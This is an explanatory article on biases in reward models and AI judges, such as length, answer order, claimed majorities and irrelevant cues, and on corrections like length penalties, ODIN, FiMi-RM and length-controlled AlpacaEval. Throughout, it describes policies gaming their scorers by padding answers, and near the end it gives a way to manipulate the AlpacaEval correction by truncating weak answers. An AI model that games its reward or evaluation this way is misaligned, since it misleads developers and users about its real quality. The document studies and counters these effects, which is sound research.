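# Biases of Reward Models and AI Judges, and How Language Models Learn to Exploit Them

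## How reward models and AI judges score text

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect how good the response is. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. Chatbot developers rely heavily on both, training new models to earn high scores and ranking finished models by the same kind of score. The scores cost far less than human evaluation, but their errors follow patterns. Responses tend to score higher than they deserve when they are long, use bulleted lists, sound confident or have a familiar style, and a model trained on the scores learns to produce these features. "Scorer" here means either a reward model or an AI judge, and "policy" is the field's term for the language model being trained.

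Scorers exist because many tasks have no answer key. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Nobody can look that up as they could the name of a president. People can still say which poem they like, and choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became famous with ChatGPT, developers fit a reward model to such choices and then train the policy to score well.

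### From comparisons to a number

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that the rater preferred. The label is only relative, since, as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong and the preferred one merely less so. It also doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred that response. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced this to a win or loss for training.

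To get from wins and losses to a score, one needs some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first response about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

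To train a reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, and adjust the whole network until the raters' actual choices become probable. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores above, this loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the first response and 1.70 if the rater chose the second, and the correction to the score gap is about four and a half times as strong in the second case.

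The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A regression picks up whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are both more accurate and longer, a score that tracks length may fit the labels nearly as well as one that tracks accuracy, and nothing in the loss favors accuracy. More data of the same kind does not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

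The model also simplifies how people choose. It assumes that only the score difference matters and that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), both assumptions fail in practice. The scores have no fixed zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can add any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing any predicted preference. An answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.4 on another.

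### The kinds of scorer

The network described so far is a classifier reward model. It outputs a single number without an explanation, and its scoring criteria come from the preference pairs it was trained on.

A prompted judge needs no preference training of its own. Zheng and colleagues established the usual format in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Their pairwise prompt gives the judge a user's question and two answers, asks for a short explanation, and then asks for a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, so its designers anticipated these biases. A single-score version asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The judge may also receive a reference answer for comparison, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge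 is unreliable.

Developers can also train a language model further on examples of evaluation to produce a trained generative judge, which still gives its verdict as text. Prometheus and Auto-J are early examples, though Lambert finds few documented training recipes that use them. He thinks most teams don't need to train their own judge because the leading general models already get plenty of training for this task.

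A reasoning judge writes a long chain of reasoning before it gives a verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats reasoning judges as a further step in the same family. The line between them and earlier judges is not sharp, because the 2023 prompt already asked for an explanation first. The survey also lists hybrids that write a critique and then output a scalar.

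The last kind scores text against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. It has five hard rules, such as that the response must include exactly five distinct artifacts, and five looser principles, such as that it should use engaging language. He also prints a scheme for science questions in which desirable items have weights from 1 to 5 and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2. A response that meets items worth 5 and 3, misses one worth 1 and makes a mistake worth −2 scores 6.

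That total is again a single number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as a weakness of checklist grading, because the judge's sense of absolute quality has to stay steady from one prompt to the next. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that most systems have a language model write the rubric under one "universal evaluator" prompt. A rubric item about engaging language leaves about as much room for the judge's taste as grading without a rubric. Rubrics seem to help on average. In the tests of *OpenRubrics* (2025), a commercial model averaged 64.9 over ten columns of benchmark results when it judged directly, and 71.3 when it used rubrics from a second model. On the first of the ten, however, its score fell from 89.6 to 79.6 with the rubrics.

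### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a judge is to rank models. The judge compares two models' answers to a few hundred prompts, and each model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A biased judge produces a misleading ranking but does not change the models.

Developers also use scores to choose training data. In rejection sampling, they draw perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, keep those that a reward model rates highest, and fine-tune the policy on them. AI judges can also label preference pairs in place of human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias. The bias in human labels is low only in relative terms, since Lambert also warns that human preference data are biased toward verbosity, formatting and flattery.

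Best-of-n applies the same selection when the model is used. The system draws n responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change which response is shown.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated ones more probable. Left unchecked, the policy would drift toward odd text on which the scorer happens to give high marks. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model and maximize

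average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y that the policy writes, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the policy and the starting model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. A larger β penalizes the policy more for moving away from the starting model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents its responses from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026.

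This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, with r(y) as the reward,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, the best policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The proof is short. The objective is the average, under π, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β × KL(π ‖ π*) plus β log Z, and the second part does not depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum lies at π = π*.

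Real training only approximates this optimum. At the optimum, if two responses differ in reward by β, optimization multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e, about 2.7, even if the whole difference comes from a bias. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the scores matters. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically, and therefore get the same result on any test of ranking accuracy, can still produce different policies.

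Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

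−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It needs no scorer and no fresh samples during training, which explains much of its popularity, although Lambert cites several comparisons in which it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Because the policy learns directly from the pairs, it can still pick up any bias in their labels, including an AI judge's bias when the judge wrote them.

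### When a preference counts as a bias

A longer answer may contain a needed step or warning that a shorter one leaves out, so a scorer's preference for longer answers is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the value of the added content. The same is true of any other surface feature, meaning a property of a response that can change while its substance stays the same. Claims of bias therefore require a standard for how much the feature should affect the score, and researchers use three such standards.

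One way to test for bias is to use correctness as the standard. The test can compare two responses that are both right or both wrong to see whether style changes the score, or compare a plain right answer with a polished wrong one. This is the most reliable standard available because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it works only for questions with checkable answers, which excludes requests for poems and much else that people ask chatbots. It can also suggest bias where there is none. When two explanations are both correct, the better organized one may be more useful to the reader, in which case the scorer is right to prefer it.

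Informed human preference is a standard that covers more cases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the scorers' choices with the majority. By this standard, a preference for lists may not be much of a bias, because people also liked the list versions, and the reward models tested came closest to the human majority on that feature. But raters share some of the weaknesses the comparison is meant to detect. A rater who cannot check a claim may reward its confident phrasing, and if the scorer does the same, the comparison shows no bias. Raters therefore need to be informed, but few studies can show how informed theirs were. A majority vote also hides how evenly the raters split.

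The third standard is invariance under rewriting. A researcher has a language model rewrite a response to change one feature but keep the substance, then checks whether the score changes. The method works on any prompt, but the result is unreliable if the rewrite also changes the substance. One sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues starts with a single sentence on how regular exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The longer version is wordy, but it also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and the stress hormone cortisol, so a scorer that favors it may be responding partly to the added information. Even a perfect rewrite would show only that the scorer is sensitive to the feature, and some sensitivity is appropriate, since numbered steps do make a recipe easier to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore expect a scorer to favor the altered version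 about as often as people do, rather than to be indifferent between the two.

Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, once the prompt and all the other listed features are known, the expected true quality of a response no longer depends on it. Nobody observes true quality directly, and whether a feature is spurious depends on the collection of responses. For example, length could be spurious among encyclopedia-style answers but informative among proofs. The researchers accept that their test will often classify length as relevant because it correlates with quality in ordinary data, even where part of a scorer's preference for length is unjustified.

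## Length bias and its corrections

Researchers at first treated longer answers as a side effect of training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of summaries, and the models' summaries grew longer. This made length a confound, because raters who preferred the new summaries may have liked the content or just the length. Later researchers reported the same growth but, according to Singhal, Xu and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), largely dismissed it as an artifact of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

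AlpacaEval, a 2023 automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers, originally did not control for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was a deliberate choice, because people had shown a preference for longer answers similar to GPT-4's in the data. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, developers could exploit GPT-4's preference to a degree that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

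### How much of the gain is length

Two papers from October 2023 focused on length bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a large set of rated chatbot conversations. Longer answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the underlying language model. After training on these scores, a policy based on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, wrote answers about a third longer than before, while answers from two other policies grew by less than a tenth.

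Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. Answers got longer on all three datasets, growing from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT.

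The researchers separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from better scores at the same length, and the rest came from longer answers. Better scores at the same length accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

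They then took the reward model away and trained on length alone, with the reward

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earned 1 and a 78-token answer earned 0.5, whatever they contained. The table gives average lengths, and win rates against the starting model, for which 50% would be a tie. Its last column involves no training: the starting model writes eight answers and keeps the longest.

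| Dataset | Starting model | PPO on the reward model | PPO on length only | Longest of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 141 tokens, 48% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 117 tokens, 52% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 249 tokens, 57% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement, so a rise in win rate is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything deeper than length. The result doesn't prove that the reward models learned only length, because the simulated annotators that decided the win rates were built from language models and may favor length themselves.

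Reward models favor longer answers much more strongly than the preference data does. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the label on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training. On most pairs, the model scored the two answers about equally. When it scored one clearly higher, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident errors were on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. The model seems to have learned to favor length from a fairly small set of easy pairs and then applied that rule everywhere.

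### Length growth without a reward model

DPO trains without a reward model, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Helpful and Harmless conversations and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) produced longer answers.

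One proposed explanation for DPO's length bias comes from the reward that DPO defines implicitly. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote. The bias thus appeared mainly on text unlike the training data, so checking held-out preference pairs would not have revealed it.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the bias to the loss. A response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a long response can affect the loss more than a short one even when the labels are balanced. The paper's fix changes how the likelihood enters the loss, which shortens outputs by 10 to 40% and improves results, especially on reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since a length-sensitive loss could also produce an implicit reward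 that generalizes badly.

### Length penalties and balanced data

The simplest correction subtracts a charge for every token:

r′(y) = r(y) − α × len(y).

With α = 0.01, an answer 100 tokens longer than another needs one more point from the reward model to get the same adjusted reward. Singhal and colleagues used a version that adjusts to the scale of the rewards, r′ = r + (1 − len/N) × s, where N is a maximum length and s is a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. An answer of length N gets no adjustment, and one half as long gains half a standard deviation. With this version, training failed to converge on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

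A stronger KL penalty also keeps answers short, with a similar drawback. Tripling it on WebGPT cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, but the win rate against ordinary PPO was only 45%. The KL penalty restrains every kind of change, including useful ones. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's distance from its starting model and the length of its answers, so limiting that distance is a crude way to limit length.

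Developers can instead remove the length bias from the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for every length gap, the preferred answer was as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. The results varied widely by dataset. On Stack, the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and still beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length stayed at 0.62. Length-balanced pairs can therefore still produce a length-biased reward model, perhaps because a few easy pairs continue to dominate training.

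### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Another approach lets a reward model learn the length bias in a part that developers can discard. Shen and colleagues trained two models jointly, as a "product of experts", to predict raters' choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The second had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input to disrupt the meaning of the text, so that it would pick up crude features such as length. Only the main model supplied rewards to the policy. Human annotators gave the resulting Alpaca policy a score of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. Its answers grew by about 14%, compared with a third under ordinary PPO.

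The separation was incomplete. Correlations between reward and length fell only partly, in one case from 0.39 to 0.30. When the researchers enlarged the second model to about 7 billion parameters, it predicted 66.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 67.5% for the main model. Always choosing the longer answer is correct only 56 to 63% of the time on the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, so the second model, which was meant to capture only bias, had probably learned a good deal about quality too.

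Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use one network with two output layers, or heads, and tell the network explicitly which feature to separate. One head gives a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The usual preference loss applies to their sum:

−log σ( Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected) ).

Training also minimizes

|ρ(Q, len)| − ρ(L, len),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, computed over the current batch of responses. The first term pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length, and the second pushes the length score toward a correlation of 1. A third loss, |W_Q · W_L|, makes the heads' weight vectors perpendicular so that they read different features of the network's internal state. Setting the quality weights to zero would satisfy both extra losses without learning anything, so the researchers normalize the weights to prevent it. Once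 training ends, they discard L and reward the policy with Q alone.

On a public set of rated conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The correction looks less complete when the test pairs are split by which answer raters chose. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where they had chosen the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one, which is still worse than guessing. Zero correlation over a batch does not guarantee neutrality within each pair, because a batch mixes responses to many prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing two responses to the same prompt.

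Chen and colleagues evaluated the trained policies by plotting GPT-4's judgments against average answer length, and counted only a higher score at the same length as an improvement. ODIN did better by this measure than a tuned length penalty under two reinforcement learning algorithms. They also asked eight college students to compare models on 60 prompts, choosing models whose answers had similar average lengths. The students preferred the ODIN-trained models to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, by a margin that grew with length. The study was small, but matching the average lengths removes the most obvious confound.

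### The length term in DPO

For DPO, Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective from which the method follows. They maximize r(y) − α|y| minus the usual KL penalty, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. The derivation then runs as for ordinary DPO and ends in the same loss with one extra term:

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) ).

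The added term penalizes length despite its plus sign, because the length difference now accounts for part of the rater's choice and leaves less for the policy to learn. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the added term and α = 0.01, the weight falls to σ(−0.5), or 0.38, when the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter, so the policy learns more from pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer.

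The correction kept answer lengths much closer to those of the starting model without significantly changing win rates as judged by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 favors long answers, these win rates probably understate the improvement. Compared with ordinary DPO models whose answers a large β had kept equally short, the corrected models had win rates close to 20% higher on the conversations and 15% higher on the summaries.

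On the conversations, ordinary DPO's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The run with a length term improved more slowly at first but kept improving for two full passes, and it ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that growing longer is the easiest way to lower the loss, and that the model learns more complex aspects of the preferences when the length term restricts this. They tested only one model size on two fairly small datasets.

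### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Operators of a benchmark that relies on a commercial judge cannot retrain the judge, so they need a different method. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois and colleagues kept these verdicts and estimated what they would have been if both answers had been equally long.

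They do this with a logistic regression. For tested model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(m wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δlen/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ).

The first term represents the difference in general quality between the models. In the second, Δlen is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than the other. After fitting the regression to the real verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

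For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons has log-odds of log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. If its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.525, length contributes 0.525 × tanh(1) = 0.40. Removing that leaves 0.005, or a win rate of 50.1%, so length accounted for nearly all of the model's lead.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game with a prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places in the corrected ranking, while several open models that had gone through preference training fell 8. This fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

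The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous chatbots' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but the difference is not conclusive with so few models (reported p = 0.07).

Someone who knows the correction's formula could exploit it by leaving a model's best answers intact and cutting the others to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. In the researchers' test, this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then penalized large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%. A simpler alternative, averaging separately over the instructions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, was far more vulnerable.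 The regression can also correct for other features, and is known as style control when it corrects for length and formatting together.

### Local and non-linear corrections

A fixed charge per token assumes that each additional token adds the same amount of unearned reward. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, drop this assumption and correct the scores of a finished reward model. According to Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the method fits a linear regression to the points in the neighborhood of each response. In simplified form, the corrected score is

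r′(y) = r(y) − b(len(y)),

where b is the score that the local fit predicts for a response of that length. Suppose answers of around 200 tokens typically score 1.8 and answers of around 400 tokens typically score 2.6. A 400-token answer with a score of 2.5 is then slightly below par for its length, at −0.1, and a 200-token answer with a score of 2.0 is above par, at +0.2. The shorter answer wins after correction, although it had the lower score before. No retraining is necessary.

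Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, builds a curved correction into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model, which acquires a length bias. They then train a second, very small network, whose only input is the length of each response, to output a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, they continue training the reward model on the preference loss plus |ρ(r, b)|, the absolute correlation between its score r and the small network's output b. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the small one can follow the bias as it changes.

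In the fitted curve, the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly, so a straight line is a poor model.

The next table gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The accuracy columns split the test pairs by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer. For the last two columns, each reward model relabeled 8,000 preference pairs for DPO, and GPT-4 compared the trained policy with its starting model.

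| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Tokens per answer after DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, because FiMi-RM lost about as much on one group as it gained on the other. Developers who compared only overall accuracy would see no reason to adopt it. The policy's uncorrected win rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%, so the improvement does not depend on using a length-corrected benchmark. However, FiMi-RM's own developers ran the comparison, and they used DPO and best-of-n but not PPO, which they considered too resource-intensive and too sensitive to its settings.

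### Overcorrection

If a reward model's length bias levels off but the length penalty keeps growing, the penalty will be too large for long answers. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and then stops growing. A correct 400-token answer that should score 3 gets 4, and a wrong 100-token answer that should score 1 gets 2. A penalty of 0.01 per token exactly cancels the bias for answers of up to 100 tokens, but it reduces these two scores to 0 and 1. The wrong answer now scores higher, although the uncorrected reward model ranked the two correctly.

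Fein and colleagues (2026) found a reversed length bias in several recently released reward models, which penalize verbosity and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Earlier results showed milder reversals. Balancing the WebGPT data changed the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13. In Park and colleagues' DPO experiments with a large α, the implicit reward fell with length on the dataset's answers but still rose with length on the policy's own. The same correction was too strong for the dataset and too weak for the policy's answers, so developers who tune it on preference pairs may choose the wrong strength for the policy they are about to train.

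### Whether length carries real information

Most of these methods are designed to produce scores that have no relation to length, which may be the wrong target, an objection Zhao and colleagues raise against their own work. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some prompts ask for a long answer, so the true correlation between length and preference may well be positive. A method that forces the correlation to zero would then underrate complete answers. Local regression has the same weakness, because it treats the typical score at each length as bias even if longer answers are better on average.

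The length-only experiment offers some support for the objection. On WebGPT, answers from the policy that PPO had trained for length were 118 tokens long and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples were 141 tokens long and won only 48%, so the annotators were evidently responding to something other than token count. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, because repetitive padding would move a policy far from its starting model and added description would not. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer answers and won less often, 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can therefore lead a model to include more information under the right constraint.

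With further optimization, answers can grow longer without becoming more informative. Shen and colleagues trained a summarizer with and without a KL penalty. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%, despite its bias toward longer text. In comparisons at matched length, correcting the rewards for length bias with either ODIN or the DPO length term produced better answers. This should not have happened if the uncorrected rewards had favored long answers only for their content.

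Dubois and colleagues treat length as one way a model's identity affects the verdict, and their regression estimates the effect that remains once length's contribution is removed. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more, the correction also removes some credit the model deserves. However, the correction moved the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters. If those voters had valued extra length as much as GPT-4 did, it should have moved the ranking away from theirs. This suggests that most of the credit removed was excess, at least for ranking models on short everyday instructions.

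How much credit length should get depends on the prompt. A request for a proof calls for a longer answer than a request for a synonym, so a single penalty or curve cannot suit both. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu et al., 2025) addresses this with a component that analyzes the prompt and, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, reweights the reward accordingly.

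## Order effects and irrelevant cues in AI judges

The order in which a judge reads two answers has nothing to do with their quality, unlike length, which can be a sign of a fuller answer. A classifier reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot affect it, but a pairwise judge has to read one answer first. When language models became common judges in 2023, the standard prompts already included an instruction to ignore the order, but two papers from that year showed that order still affected their judgments.

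### Answer order

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on pairs of nearly equal answers. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. Position consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge reached the same verdict in both orders, was 65% for GPT-4, 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model.

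A judge can be inconsistent without favoring either position. One that flipped a coin would contradict itself on half of the pairs, but it would favor the first position about as often as the second. GPT-4, by contrast, picked whichever answer came first on 30% of the pairs and whichever came second on only 5%. For Claude-v1, the figures were 75% and 0%. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favored the first position on 11% of the pairs and the second on 29%, which suggests that part of its original preference was for the label "Assistant A".

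Order can also decide which of two models appears better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second. When ChatGPT was the judge, it favored the second answer instead, and the effect was much larger. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons from the first position and 82.5% from the second.

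Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts. It prefers A's answer on 30 prompts and B's on another 30, whatever the order, and on the remaining 40 it picks the answer that comes first. Its position consistency is 60%. A wins 70% of the comparisons if its answers always come first, and 30% if they always come second. The usual remedy is to average the two orders, which gives 50%, but 40 of the 100 prompts still provide no information about which model is better.

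Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. If the first position adds one point on a ten-point scale, answers that deserve 7 and 6.5 get 8 and 6.5 in one order and 7 and 7.5 in the other, so the verdict flips. When the answers deserve 8 and 5, the better one wins in either order. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4, whose verdicts were unstable when its scores for the two answers differed by a point or less and fairly stable when they differed by three or more. Because GPT-4 supplied those scores itself, comparisons between models of known strength are better evidence. In the MT-Bench experiments, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a close rival, and 98.8% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

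Order effects are therefore a small problem when separating good models from bad ones, but a larger one when ranking the top models. They may also matter in training when a judge compares two responses from the same policy, since these are often similar in quality.

Higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of math pairs, compared with 36% of humanities pairs, yet its confident verdicts on math were often wrong. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its overall consistency from 65% to 77.5% but left its agreement with human raters about the same.

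### Reported majorities and irrelevant facts

A judge's prompt may also contain statements that should not affect the verdict. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of such statements on 16 models. To test for the bandwagon effect, they added an invented statistic after the instructions, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." To test for distraction, they added an irrelevant fact about one of the systems, such as that it likes oranges and apples. They counted how often the judge chose the system named in the added statement. Random choice would give about 25%, because each pair appears in both orders and the choice counts only if the judge picks the named system both times.

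ChatGPT followed the invented majority in 86% of cases and Vicuna in 81%. Human raters were also susceptible, but less so, at 47%. The irrelevant fact swayed Vicuna in 78% of cases, people in 35% and ChatGPT in only 6%. GPT-4 scored zero on both tests, which is below chance, so it may have reacted against the added sentences rather than ignored them.

Counting only how often a judge chose the named system would miss such a reaction. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead counted how often a verdict stayed the same after they added a cue. They also ran the unaltered prompt twice, since judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is the same. Their cues were a note that 90% of people preferred one answer, a remark that its author loved pasta, and a fabricated citation. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

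| Judge | Same prompt again | Order swapped | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 87.8 |
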